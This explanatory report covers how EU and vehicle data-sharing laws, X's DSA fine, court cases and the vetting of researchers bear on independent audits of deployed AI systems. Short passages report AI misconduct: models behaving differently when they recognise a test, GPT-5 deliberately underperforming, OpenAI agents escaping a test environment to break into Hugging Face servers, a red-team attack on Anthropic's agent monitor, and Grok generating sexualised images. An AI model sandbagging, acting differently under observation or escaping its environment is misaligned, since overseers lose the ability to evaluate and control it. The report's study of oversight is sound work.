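# Mandatory data-sharing laws as a source of data for independent AI safety research

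## What an outside audit of a deployed AI system needs

Mandatory data-sharing laws require companies to give outsiders data about products that people already use. Legislators mostly wrote them for other purposes, such as exposing the harms of social media, letting owners choose who repairs their machines, or finding out why cars crash. Many of these products now run AI, so the laws may also provide evidence for independent AI safety research. The main candidates are Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms and search engines; the EU's Data Act, which covers devices that collect data; and the recording and crash-reporting duties that several countries place on vehicle makers.

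A deployed AI system is one that the public or a company's customers already use, such as a chatbot, the AI-written summaries above search results or the driving software of a robotaxi. In an outside audit, people whom the system's maker does not direct examine how it behaves or what harm it does. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), published as *Why Independent Researchers Need Better Access to Platform Data*, Brandi Geurkink, who heads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, explained the need for outsiders by comparing platform users with people who live beside a polluted river. The residents can fill a bucket, send the water to a laboratory and take the result to court, but users of an online platform have no equivalent way to collect evidence.

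An auditor wants to know whether a system does something harmful, how often and to whom, what causes it, and whether the company's fix worked. The later questions are much harder to answer. A single conversation can show that a chatbot can give a fourteen-year-old advice on hiding an eating disorder. But only the company holds the records needed to show that this happens in one of every thousand such conversations and that it began with a particular update.

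### Five kinds of evidence

The outputs users saw are the most obvious data to request, but for many systems they are hard to reconstruct because a feed or search summary differs from person to person and from hour to hour. An auditor studying what voters read about a candidate in the week before an election needs a record of what the service showed them. LK Seiling, who coordinates a project in Berlin that tracks requests for platform data, told Hendrix that researchers can now, in theory, request such individual records under EU law.

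Logs of real use record what people typed, what came earlier in the conversation, and which tools the system called. An auditor could use them to check, for instance, whether a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in the first message still refuses it in the fortieth. Logs also contain a lot of private information, which makes them the hardest evidence to share.

An incident record describes one occasion when something went wrong. If a robotaxi hit a cyclist, the record would give the place, the speed and whether the software was driving. To measure risk, an auditor also needs exposure data, meaning the amount of use, such as miles driven or conversations held. The auditor then divides the number of incidents by that amount.

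Companies also run experiments and measure risks themselves, and some of this work answers questions that outsiders could hardly study. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. TechDefused reported that students who used the company's "study mode" scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics than a control group without AI, while the result for neuroscience was inconclusive. OpenAI chose to make that trial public, but an auditor would also want to see the experiments that a company kept private and the details of how it measures risk. For example, OpenAI explained in the safety documentation for an August 2026 update of its GPT-5.6 model that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens there, and capability tests at the highest. The safety scores therefore reflect typical quick answers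 better than long answers that use more reasoning.

Finally, an auditor needs technical access to the model and its version history. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers in cybersecurity and biosafety received GPT-5 both with and without its safety measures before its release. Several organisations could also read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This let them identify cases where the model deliberately performed below its ability. A version history records which model ran when, with which settings and safeguards. Without one, an auditor who tested GPT-5.6 in July and again in September might mistake two different models for the same one.

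### Incidents, exposure data and versions

An invented example shows why exposure data and version numbers matter. Suppose that in June users report 40 harmful answers from chatbot A, which had 80 million conversations that month, and 10 from chatbot B, which had 5 million. A has more reports in total, but B has four times as many per conversation. Suppose also that A's maker replaced the model on 23 June without changing the product's name. Without version numbers, an auditor might attribute all 40 reports to one model.

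| System | Reports | Conversations | Reports per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot B, all of June | 10 | 5 million | 2.0 |
| Chatbot A, all of June | 40 | 80 million | 0.5 |
| Chatbot A, old model | 10 | 60 million | 0.17 |
| Chatbot A, new model | 30 | 20 million | 1.5 |

Dividing reports by use reverses the ranking, with B producing four times as many reports per conversation as A. Splitting A's figures by version shows that the new model draws about nine times as many reports as the old one. A regulator with only the raw counts would have investigated the wrong company, and monthly rates alone would not have revealed the bad update.

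Even the corrected figures are reliable only if users of both products are equally likely to report harm and chance has little effect, and ten reports give little support for either assumption. Still, the auditor cannot begin without the conversation counts and the date of the switch, which the company holds.

### What testing a public product can establish

Outsiders can learn a lot without special access. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot the same question many times, change the supposed user's name, age or language, compare the answers with a competitor's, and repeat the tests after an update. Many developers also sell access through an API, an interface that lets one program query another, so researchers can automate the work. These tests can prove that a failure exists and measure how often a given prompt triggers it.

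Outside testing cannot show how often a failure happens to real people, because the tester chose the prompts. A new test account lacks the months of history that may shape a regular user's answers, and a model reached through an API may run without the consumer product's filters. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this behaviour among the main limits of testing only a finished model. Another limit, which Apollo heard from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Examples include whether the company's monitoring covers every deployment and what staff do when it raises an alarm.

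In March 2026, the AI developer Anthropic let one METR employee spend three weeks attacking part of the system it uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The exercise uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Prompting through an API would not have found them, yet most outside evaluation of the leading models has been done that way, according to the same paper.

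### Access by permission

Anything beyond public testing has mostly depended on the company's consent. Social media platforms have the longest record of this, and it is discouraging. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed in near real time what was spreading on its platforms, in August 2024; X introduced steep new fees for its API; Reddit changed its terms of access. Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, who listed these changes for Hendrix, saw a perverse incentive to restrict access. Twitter and Facebook had become the most studied platforms because they were the most open, and a platform that restricts access attracts less scrutiny. He also pointed out that public posts had become valuable as training material for AI, and that Meta now offers some researchers a replacement for CrowdTangle, its Content Library.

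The terms of researcher programmes can undermine the research. According to CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, TikTok's terms required researchers to refresh their data every fifteen days and send their papers to the company thirty days in advance, and forbade them to share the data. Researchers who collect data without permission risk cease-and-desist letters, lawsuits over breaches of terms of service and blocked accounts, according to Geurkink. In a 2025 survey of 91 independent researchers by her coalition, reported by Tech Policy Press, six in ten struggled to get the basic data they needed.

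AI developers work with outside evaluators under contract. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements. Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement and must get written approval before publishing their work. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and, in one excerpt, the terms of the agreement itself. Another excerpt exempts findings on model versions already available to the public. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators and says that payment does not depend on the results.

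Pressure for better outside audits grew after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate on its premises for six days. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to host "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), to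 ask for editorial control, disclosure of conflicts of interest and openness about the terms of access.

Within weeks, a dispute showed how much such arrangements depend on the host. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. OpenAI disputes this. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy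 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and drew no link to METR or the incident.

The public evidence does not establish the reason for the dismissals at OpenAI. The company has not disclosed the specific violations, and Korbak's account of the reason rests on a conversation. Wang said the company gave a different reason in her case, which was that she had access to an executive's email. She says she received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to limit what outside auditors may see.

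OpenAI continued to work with METR, and on 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four assessors, alongside Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The access, however, is narrower than Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce sets out its conditions and says its access does not compare to an employee's. Its pilot lasts six weeks. Its staff may ask for more material, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI may also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Transluce keeps editorial control, takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined.

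In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

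The subject matter of the assessments limits an auditor of deployed systems more than the terms do. The first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI mentions resources such as model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is deeper technical access than any outsider had a few years ago, and it includes some of the company's own risk measurements. OpenAI's examples do not include logs of the public's conversations, incident records or usage figures.

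An evaluator who wants to be invited back also has a reason to soften criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's rules on independence cannot remove this incentive, and gives the example of an imagined evaluator who fears that an unfavorable report will lose him the next invitation. The argument is about incentives, and evaluators with inside access have published unwelcome findings, such as a November report on how far AI already speeds up Anthropic's own research, which alarmed many in the field. But a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement, and the evaluator has no right to insist.

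### Three legal routes and four questions

A statute can take at least part of that decision away from the company. How much depends on who may request data, which data they may request, for what purpose, and who decides whether to refuse. In the Transluce pilot, one invited organisation, with staff whom OpenAI has approved, may request selected models, test results and transcripts to assess the company's alignment evaluations. OpenAI decides whether to refuse a request, although Transluce can take a disagreement to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The laws' terms on these four points are quite different from the pilot's.

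Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to designated services, which are online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has placed under the Act's strictest tier. It covers an AI system only if the system is such a service or part of one. Researchers have a right to data that anyone can see on the service (public-data access, Article 40(12)) and, under tighter conditions, to data that only the company holds (internal-data access, Article 40(4)). In both cases they must be studying systemic risks, the harms to society that the Act lists, such as illegal content or damage to elections, minors or health. For internal data, researchers apply to a national coordinator, the authority that applies the Act in each EU country. According to Internet Policy Review, the coordinator checks, among other things, that they belong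 to a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests. The coordinator, not the company, then decides whether to order access. Applications opened on 29 October 2025, and Seiling told Hendrix that researchers outside Europe may also apply if the risk they study concerns the EU.

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. Connected products are devices such as cars, robots or medical equipment that collect data about their use or surroundings and can transmit it. Anyone who owns, rents or leases one may demand the data from the data holder, usually the manufacturer, and may have it sent to a third party. The user does not need a research purpose or an official's approval. Researchers have no claim of their own under this route, so they must find users willing to make the request for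 them, and they receive data only from those users' devices.

Vehicle rules provide data through onboard recorders and crash reports. Crash recorders store a few seconds of data around a collision, and automation recorders store when an automated driving system was on, signaled the driver to take over or was overridden. Rules on who may read this data vary by country and seldom give researchers priority. Since 2021, the US federal road-safety regulator has also required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It publishes much of what it receives, and anyone may download those reports for any purpose, but they do not include the number of miles driven.

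## X and researchers' access to public posts

Researchers who want public data under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act apply to the platform rather than to a national coordinator, so the platform is the first to decide who gets access. X, formerly Twitter, has had to comply since 28 August 2023, and much of the official interpretation of the clause has come from disputes over its refusals. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, with a third of the amount for failing to give researchers access.

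The European Commission explains its reasoning on researchers in about 70 pages of its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). The US House Judiciary Committee, which said it had obtained the document under subpoena, posted a partly redacted copy in January 2026. The Commission itself published the 181-page decision in May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

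### What Article 40(12) requires

The right belongs to researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and ask for no more than their project needs. People who work for nonprofit organisations qualify. X required applicants to belong to a research organisation and rejected those based outside the EU, citing data protection. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the Commission rejected both conditions. Affiliation with a research organisation is required only for access to internal data. The research must concern a risk in the EU, but the researcher can live anywhere, and X must ensure that any transfer of personal data abroad is lawful.

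The data must be "publicly accessible" in the service's online interface, and the platform must supply it in real time where technically possible. This right does not cover private messages or internal logs. The Act does not define "publicly accessible", so each platform has set its own definition. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that Meta has changed its definition three times since it launched its research tool.

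Researchers may use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. X read this narrowly. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American researcher who wants to collect posts about elections in several countries, some in the EU, to study covert influence campaigns. X would have objected that the project studied what bad actors do on X, not how X's systems work, and that it was not "directly and exclusively" about the EU. The Commission replied that the way people use a platform is part of the risk, and that a study may look at other countries if the comparison helps explain what happens in Europe. In its view, "solely" restricts how researchers use the data, while the project itself only has to contribute to knowledge of the risk. It is still unclear whether a researcher could reuse the data for a paper on another subject.

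The Act requires platforms to give access "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Democracy Reporting International's *Overview of Platform Data Access Mechanisms (2025)* surveyed seven platforms and found stated review times ranging from 15 business days to six weeks. X gave no timeline, and in the organisation's experience a review there could last more than eight months. The survey also found that application forms usually ask for a fixed schedule and a detailed method, which may in effect exclude investigative journalists.

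The clause does not mention scraping, the automated copying of web pages by a researcher's own program. X argued that it did not prohibit approved researchers from scraping, that it had good reasons to refuse indiscriminate scraping, and that the Act leaves platforms free to ban scraping. The Commission concluded that a contractual ban on independent collection directly contradicts Article 40(12). It added that researchers who meet the conditions need not ask permission first, because waiting for an answer could be an undue delay. X can still detect and block scrapers, and Marsh and Seiling expect that a blocked researcher would then have to prove to X that they qualify.

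### How X treated applicants

Twitter used to run a free data programme for academics. After Elon Musk bought the company, X closed the programme and directed researchers it rejected to paid plans. For the first five months after the data-sharing duty took effect, X had no defined procedure for assessing applications and approved none, according to internal documents reviewed by the Commission. X responded that researchers could have requested free access through a general email address, and that charging a fee did not in itself break the law. The Commission found that fees unlawfully restrict research, particularly where the company offers no dedicated alternative.

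X later introduced an application form. It told the Commission that three employees, all part-time, assessed requests. They often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. Some applicants waited more than a month for a reply, although X required them to reply within two weeks. In May 2024 X accepted 4.7% of applications. That figure covers a single month, but it has since circulated as X's general acceptance rate because most of the other acceptance figures are blacked out in the copy that the House committee released.

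Researchers who were given access received the same package that X sold to anyone for $5,000 a month. It allowed them to retrieve a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of what Twitter's academic programme had offered, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. X's terms of service still banned scraping and crawling. Selling the data also weakened X's argument about confidentiality. As Bekavac and Palmieri point out, data that anyone can buy can hardly be too sensitive for researchers who have shown they can protect it.

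X's broader defence was that it had reasonably balanced researchers' access against its own legitimate interests when the Commission had issued no guidance. The complaint about guidance is partly fair, since the Act doesn't define "publicly accessible" or "undue delay", but uncertainty about those terms does not explain why X approved nobody for five months. The Commission, which drew on exchanges and interviews with more than 20 researchers and experts, accepted X's position only on how long access lasted. The €120 million fine included €40 million for researcher access, about €45 million for the misleading blue "verified" badge and €35 million for X's poor advertising archive, according to Brussels Signal's *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026).

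### The Berlin lawsuits

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit that studies online debate around elections, first sued X for data on elections in Germany. It lost because it had waited too long to ask for an emergency order. German courts usually expect such a request within one or two months, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). The three work for DRI and for the Society for Civil Rights, the legal nonprofit that supported the case, so their account of what happened next comes from the winning side.

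DRI wanted to look for networks of fake accounts and foreign manipulation around the Hungarian election of April 2026. This time it gave X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A judge at Berlin's regional court dismissed the application for lack of jurisdiction. Under that ruling, DRI would have had to sue in Ireland, where X has its European seat and where litigation is expensive. On 17 February 2026 the higher regional court reversed the dismissal. It treated X's refusal to share data as a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured party can sue outside the defendant's home country. It ordered X to give DRI access through its API until 30 June, without quota limits.

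X had argued that only individuals can be researchers, that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims and that its data protection measures were inadequate. The court rejected all three objections and noted that X had not identified any specific flaw in the data protection plan. It also found that the requested period, about three months on either side of election day, was proportionate.

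Under the ruling, researchers can enforce Article 40(12) themselves without waiting for the Commission to act. But the ruling was an emergency order, and other German courts are free to disagree with it. The EU's own courts have not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the Act at all (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*, October update).

### X's appeal and its promise to comply

The day before the Berlin ruling, X, its parent company xAI Holdings and Musk each challenged the fine at the EU's General Court, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. X called the Commission's investigation "incomplete and superficial" in a statement reproduced by ADF International, a legal group critical of the Act.

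The official summary of the xAI challenge, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), lists eight grounds. Only the seventh is about researchers. xAI argues there that the text of Article 40(12) does not contain the duties the Commission read into it about how much data to provide and how to provide it. Several other grounds dispute who is liable. For example, xAI objects that the Commission treated Musk and his companies as a single economic unit and fined xAI Holdings for a period before that company existed.

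In September 2026 the US government asked to join the cases brought by X and Musk. Its reasons, set out in the Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), also centre on liability. The department accuses the Commission of exceeding its jurisdiction and of disregarding the corporate structure to hold a shareholder and unrelated American companies liable. The General Court could therefore annul the decision because of whom the Commission fined, without ruling on what data researchers may access. The appeals are still pending.

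X is contesting the fine but has agreed to change its practices. Under a plan that the European Commission accepted on 16 July 2026, X will screen applications faster, provide public data for free and state in its terms that eligible researchers are not contractually barred from scraping. It must do this by mid-January 2027, and an outside auditor must then check the result. The board of national coordinators had judged the plan insufficient overall, chiefly because of the proposed audit. The Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must take into account, according to its *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

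Bekavac and Palmieri see two gaps in the plan. X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and it did not rule out blocking scrapers by technical means. They also doubt that the audit will test much. Auditors working under the Act have mostly checked whether procedures exist. X changed auditors after it received the only critical report of the first round. A more useful audit would compare what X's API delivers with what users see.

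### Approved, but with half the posts missing

Bekavac and Palmieri compared the posts that Instagram and TikTok recommend to users with the posts available through the platforms' official research tools. During the 2024 US election and the 2025 German election, they ran accounts posing as ordinary users and recorded every post recommended to those accounts. They then requested the same posts through Meta's Content Library and TikTok's Research API.

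On Instagram, 49% of the posts were unavailable because Meta's tool leaves out accounts with too few followers. Stories and live streams were missing entirely because they vanish after 24 hours, while new material can take up to four days to reach the tools. On TikTok, about a fifth of the posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken the rules, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. Some of the inaccessible posts already had millions of views. The posts most likely to be missing are therefore the ones researchers most need to study illegal content or election manipulation.

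The tools also remove much of the information attached to each post. TikTok's research API provides 32 of the 186 data fields that its browser version transmits. The missing fields include moderation labels, signs that the platform has reduced a post's reach, and labels for AI-generated content. Auditors need the AI-content label to measure how much synthetic material a feed recommends. Of the designated services in Democracy Reporting International's survey, only YouTube supplied it.

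The terms of use impose further restrictions. TikTok gives academics an API but limits nonprofits to a controlled online workspace, where it checks every script and releases only aggregated results. It has softened some of the terms that CSMaP criticised and now requires researchers to refresh their data every 30 days and submit papers seven days before publication. X can demand that researchers delete their data within 24 hours, which may make studies impossible to replicate.

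The European Commission had objected to some of this before the audit appeared. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), published in October, gives the provisional view that neither company gave researchers adequate access. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that the Commission suspected both of burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

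More than a year later, the finding against Meta remains unresolved. On 30 November 2026 Meta settled two other parts of the same case with binding promises to make it simpler to report illegal content and appeal removals, but the researcher findings were left open (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). When journalists asked why other investigations had not led to similar agreements, a Commission spokesperson said that platforms had not offered strong enough commitments (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*). TikTok settled a case in December 2025, but it concerned advertising.

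The online marketplace AliExpress settled much sooner, offering binding commitments that the Commission accepted in 2025. Democracy Reporting International cites these commitments and the X decision as confirmation that researchers may collect public data by automated means, including scraping.

Few figures exist on how often platforms approve researchers' applications for data. The designated services in the same survey used to publish application numbers under a voluntary code on disinformation but have since opted out of that reporting. Platforms now report the numbers to the EU. The main independent source is an access tracker that the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin runs with the European New School of Digital Studies. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026), a write-up of a talk by the project's staff, reports that by March 2026 the tracker showed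 X had rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok had approved about three quarters.

The tracker relies on cases that researchers report themselves, not on a representative sample. *DSA40 Data Access Tracker*, the form by Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, presents the project as a response to growing reports of refusals and delays, and this framing may attract people with a grievance. That bias should affect all platforms to some degree, so the wide gap between X and TikTok is more informative than either platform's approval rate alone. TikTok's high approval rate doesn't measure the quality of the data that successful applicants receive.

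### Counting Grok's images

Public posts can also record what an AI system does. Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on X. In late December 2025, X added a feature that let people use Grok to alter pictures posted there, and many used it to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated the scale of this in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

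Grok's account posted about 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 and used an AI tool to help identify the photorealistic, sexualised ones. These made up about 65% of the sample, and images that appeared to show children in a sexualised way made up about 0.5%. From these shares, the Center estimated that the account had posted roughly 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

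A random sample of that size is large enough for the main estimate, since sampling error would change the 65% by less than one percentage point in either direction, or about 30,000 images. The figure for children is based on only about a hundred images in the sample, so its range is roughly 18,500 to 27,500. Neither range accounts for mistakes in classifying the images.

The definition of "sexualised" matters more to the Center's estimate than the sampling does. The Center counted people in swimwear, underwear or similarly revealing clothing as sexualised. It did not analyse the prompts, and it acknowledged that it could not determine how many images showed people who had not consented or how many source photographs were already sexualised. The New York Times made a separate, more conservative estimate that at least 1.8 million (41%) of 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised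 images of women. The two counts differ in period, method and definition. Both put the total in the millions, but neither gives the number of victims.

The audit was possible because Grok's replies were public and numerous, and because the total number of images was known. Auditors of private chatbots have no such total to use as a denominator. The audit could not cover images that people made in Grok's separate app and never posted. It also could not show how often Grok refused requests or which safeguards were running on a given day, because only the company has that information.

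There is no sign that Article 40 played any part in the count. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, did try the legal route when it asked X for data for a closely related study of "nudifying" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. In *Reality check and a special present* (2025), published three months before the Grok images spread, it complained that X's refusals were holding up the project.

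### Lawsuits and entry bans

X had already sued the Center in California in 2023 over its reports on hate speech, alleging that the Center had scraped the site in breach of X's terms and improperly obtained data from a monitoring firm. X claimed that the reports had cost it millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the Center for its speech. X appealed. Other companies have used legal threats too. Marsh and Seiling recall that Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch in 2021.

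On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine against X, the US State Department announced entry bans on five Europeans. They were Imran Ahmed, the Center's chief executive; Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index; Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who head HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse; and Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of leading organised efforts to make American platforms censor and demonetise American viewpoints. The government did not cite requests for data among its reasons. Ahmed, a US permanent resident, went to court, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

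The House Judiciary Committee makes a similar accusation against the EU itself in *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), which describes European regulation as a campaign to control what Americans may say online. The part of the X decision that deals with researchers fits that description poorly, since it concerns access to posts that are already public and does not require X to remove any. Researchers have still been drawn into the dispute. According to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, the committee published documents with the unredacted names of European disinformation researchers, some of them associated with DRI. In the Berlin proceedings, X's lawyers argued that DRI's research was itself interference in the Hungarian election.

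## Internal platform data: the vetting procedure and its first applicants

Under Article 40(4) to (11) of the Digital Services Act, a national coordinator decides which researchers receive a platform's internal data. Those it approves are called "vetted researchers", and its order to the company to share the data is called a "reasoned request". The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, usually called the delegated act, which took effect on 29 October 2025. Thirteen months later, researchers had filed dozens of applications, but apparently none had received any data.

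One of the earliest applications came from two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, who wanted to study how money drives political content on TikTok. Ireland's coordinator refused it. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe what the team asked for, why the application failed and what they think the team got wrong.

### The TikTok study

The idea came from Romania's 2024 presidential election. Hidden influencer marketing and political live streams, both of which can earn money on TikTok, seemed to have unfairly helped some candidates. The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok over election risks that December, which supported the team's view that the risk was systemic. The researchers wanted to measure the risks from paid political content, examine how transparent the payments were, and analyse how TikTok and its users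 apply the platform's community guidelines.

Some of the data they requested were public posts that TikTok's research API did not reliably deliver, such as posts with particular hashtags or from particular accounts. The rest was internal data, including records of videos that people had reshared outside TikTok, content that users had reported, and TikTok's instructions for enforcing its rules.

According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*, researchers may use the internal route to request data that are public in principle but that platforms do not provide, as well as personalised recommendation histories and internal documents. Applicants who request data available elsewhere must justify the request. Under the delegated act, poor quality or unreliability of the other source is a valid reason, so the gaps that outside audits have found in TikTok's API could support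 such a request.

### Finding out which data exist

Each designated service must publish a catalogue of data that vetted researchers may request, describing how the data are structured and which form of access the company considers suitable. The catalogue should cover in particular the risks that the company has identified in its annual assessment and its measures against them. Companies may reuse documentation that they wrote for advertisers or app developers. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may request data that it leaves out, as the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, confirms in its FAQ, *Article 40 DSA*.

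The preamble to the delegated act gives examples of data that researchers can request, and several would be useful for auditing an AI system. These include records of what individual users saw and how they responded, the data used to personalise recommendations, and changelogs for moderation systems, which show what the company changed and when. The examples also include the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. They do not include direct access to a model, but the list is only illustrative.

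The published catalogues are much thinner. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) compared those that appeared from November 2025, after the Dutch team had applied. Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and APIs. TikTok, Amazon and the shopping platform Temu published tables of mostly numerical measures. The fashion retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests and documents on moderation. In a conference talk, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026). GESIS was about to launch a website to monitor them.

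A thin catalogue makes it harder to meet the legal conditions. Applicants must show that the data they request are necessary and proportionate, which is easier if the request is narrow, but outsiders do not know what a company records. *Seeing in the dark*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, describes this as a problem of "unknown unknowns" and argues that researchers may need broad access to understand how a risk arises. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a ranking update increased teenagers' exposure to diet videos. The company might hold one table that answers the question, but an auditor who does not know it exists may request several years of viewing histories, which a coordinator could reasonably find disproportionate.

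### The application and its seven conditions

Researchers apply through an online portal run by the Commission. Each application covers one service, so researchers comparing TikTok with Instagram must submit two, and every member of the team must meet the conditions in both. Applicants can send the application to the coordinator in the country where their research organisation is based or to the one where the company has its EU seat. Most designated services have their EU seat in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, usually makes the decision.

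Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, expects many applications and encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their home coordinator. The coordinator checks the file, writes an initial assessment and forwards both. Under Irish law, according to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), the forwarded file counts as an application to Coimisiún na Meán. The home coordinator's opinion does not bind the Irish regulator.

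The Dutch team applied to its home coordinator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets, on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened and one day before the delegated act took effect. The table lists the seven conditions and the applicants' account of how their application fared on each.

| Condition | What applicants must show | TikTok study |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | Every researcher belongs to a research organisation | Failed |
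| Independence | They have no commercial interests relevant to the project | Failed |
| Funding | Who pays for the research, how much and for how long | Not among the reported failures |
| Security | They can protect personal and confidential data | Failed |
| Necessity | The project needs these data for these periods, and the request is proportionate | Failed |
| Purpose | The research helps to understand systemic risks in the EU or to assess a company's measures against them | Not among the reported failures |
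| Publication | They will make the results public free of charge | Failed |

Some conditions are stricter than they look. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, not just disclose them. Under the security condition, researchers who want personal data must state their legal basis for processing it and show that they have assessed the risks to the people concerned. Weller also mentioned two international information security standards, ISO 27001 and 27002, which a university department may never have had to apply.

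Applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation. Coimisiún na Meán accepts that this may include civil society organisations that carry out scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. A freelance journalist without such an affiliation can use only the public-data route.

### The refusal

The coordinator in the country where the company is established has 80 working days to issue a reasoned request or explain to the applicant why it cannot. The period starts when the researcher submits the application, even if they submit it to the coordinator in their own country, so the initial assessment there uses up part of it. If the deciding coordinator needs longer, it must give its reasons and set a new date.

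Goanta and Iamnitchi received their answer from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, on 19 February 2026, close to the normal time limit. Affiliation should have been the simplest condition to prove, since the applicants worked full-time at universities. They failed it because they had submitted documents in a language other than English or Irish, the only two the regulator accepts for applications and supporting documents, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

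The other four failures concerned substance or detail. The team had not said enough about its independence from commercial interests. It had not sufficiently proved that it could meet the security and confidentiality requirements, or justified the data and time periods it requested. It also had not explained well enough what it would publish given the data protection concerns. By elimination, the regulator seems to have accepted the funding disclosure and the link to systemic risk, so the subject of the research was apparently not the obstacle. However, this is the applicants' summary, which does not reproduce the regulator's full reasoning.

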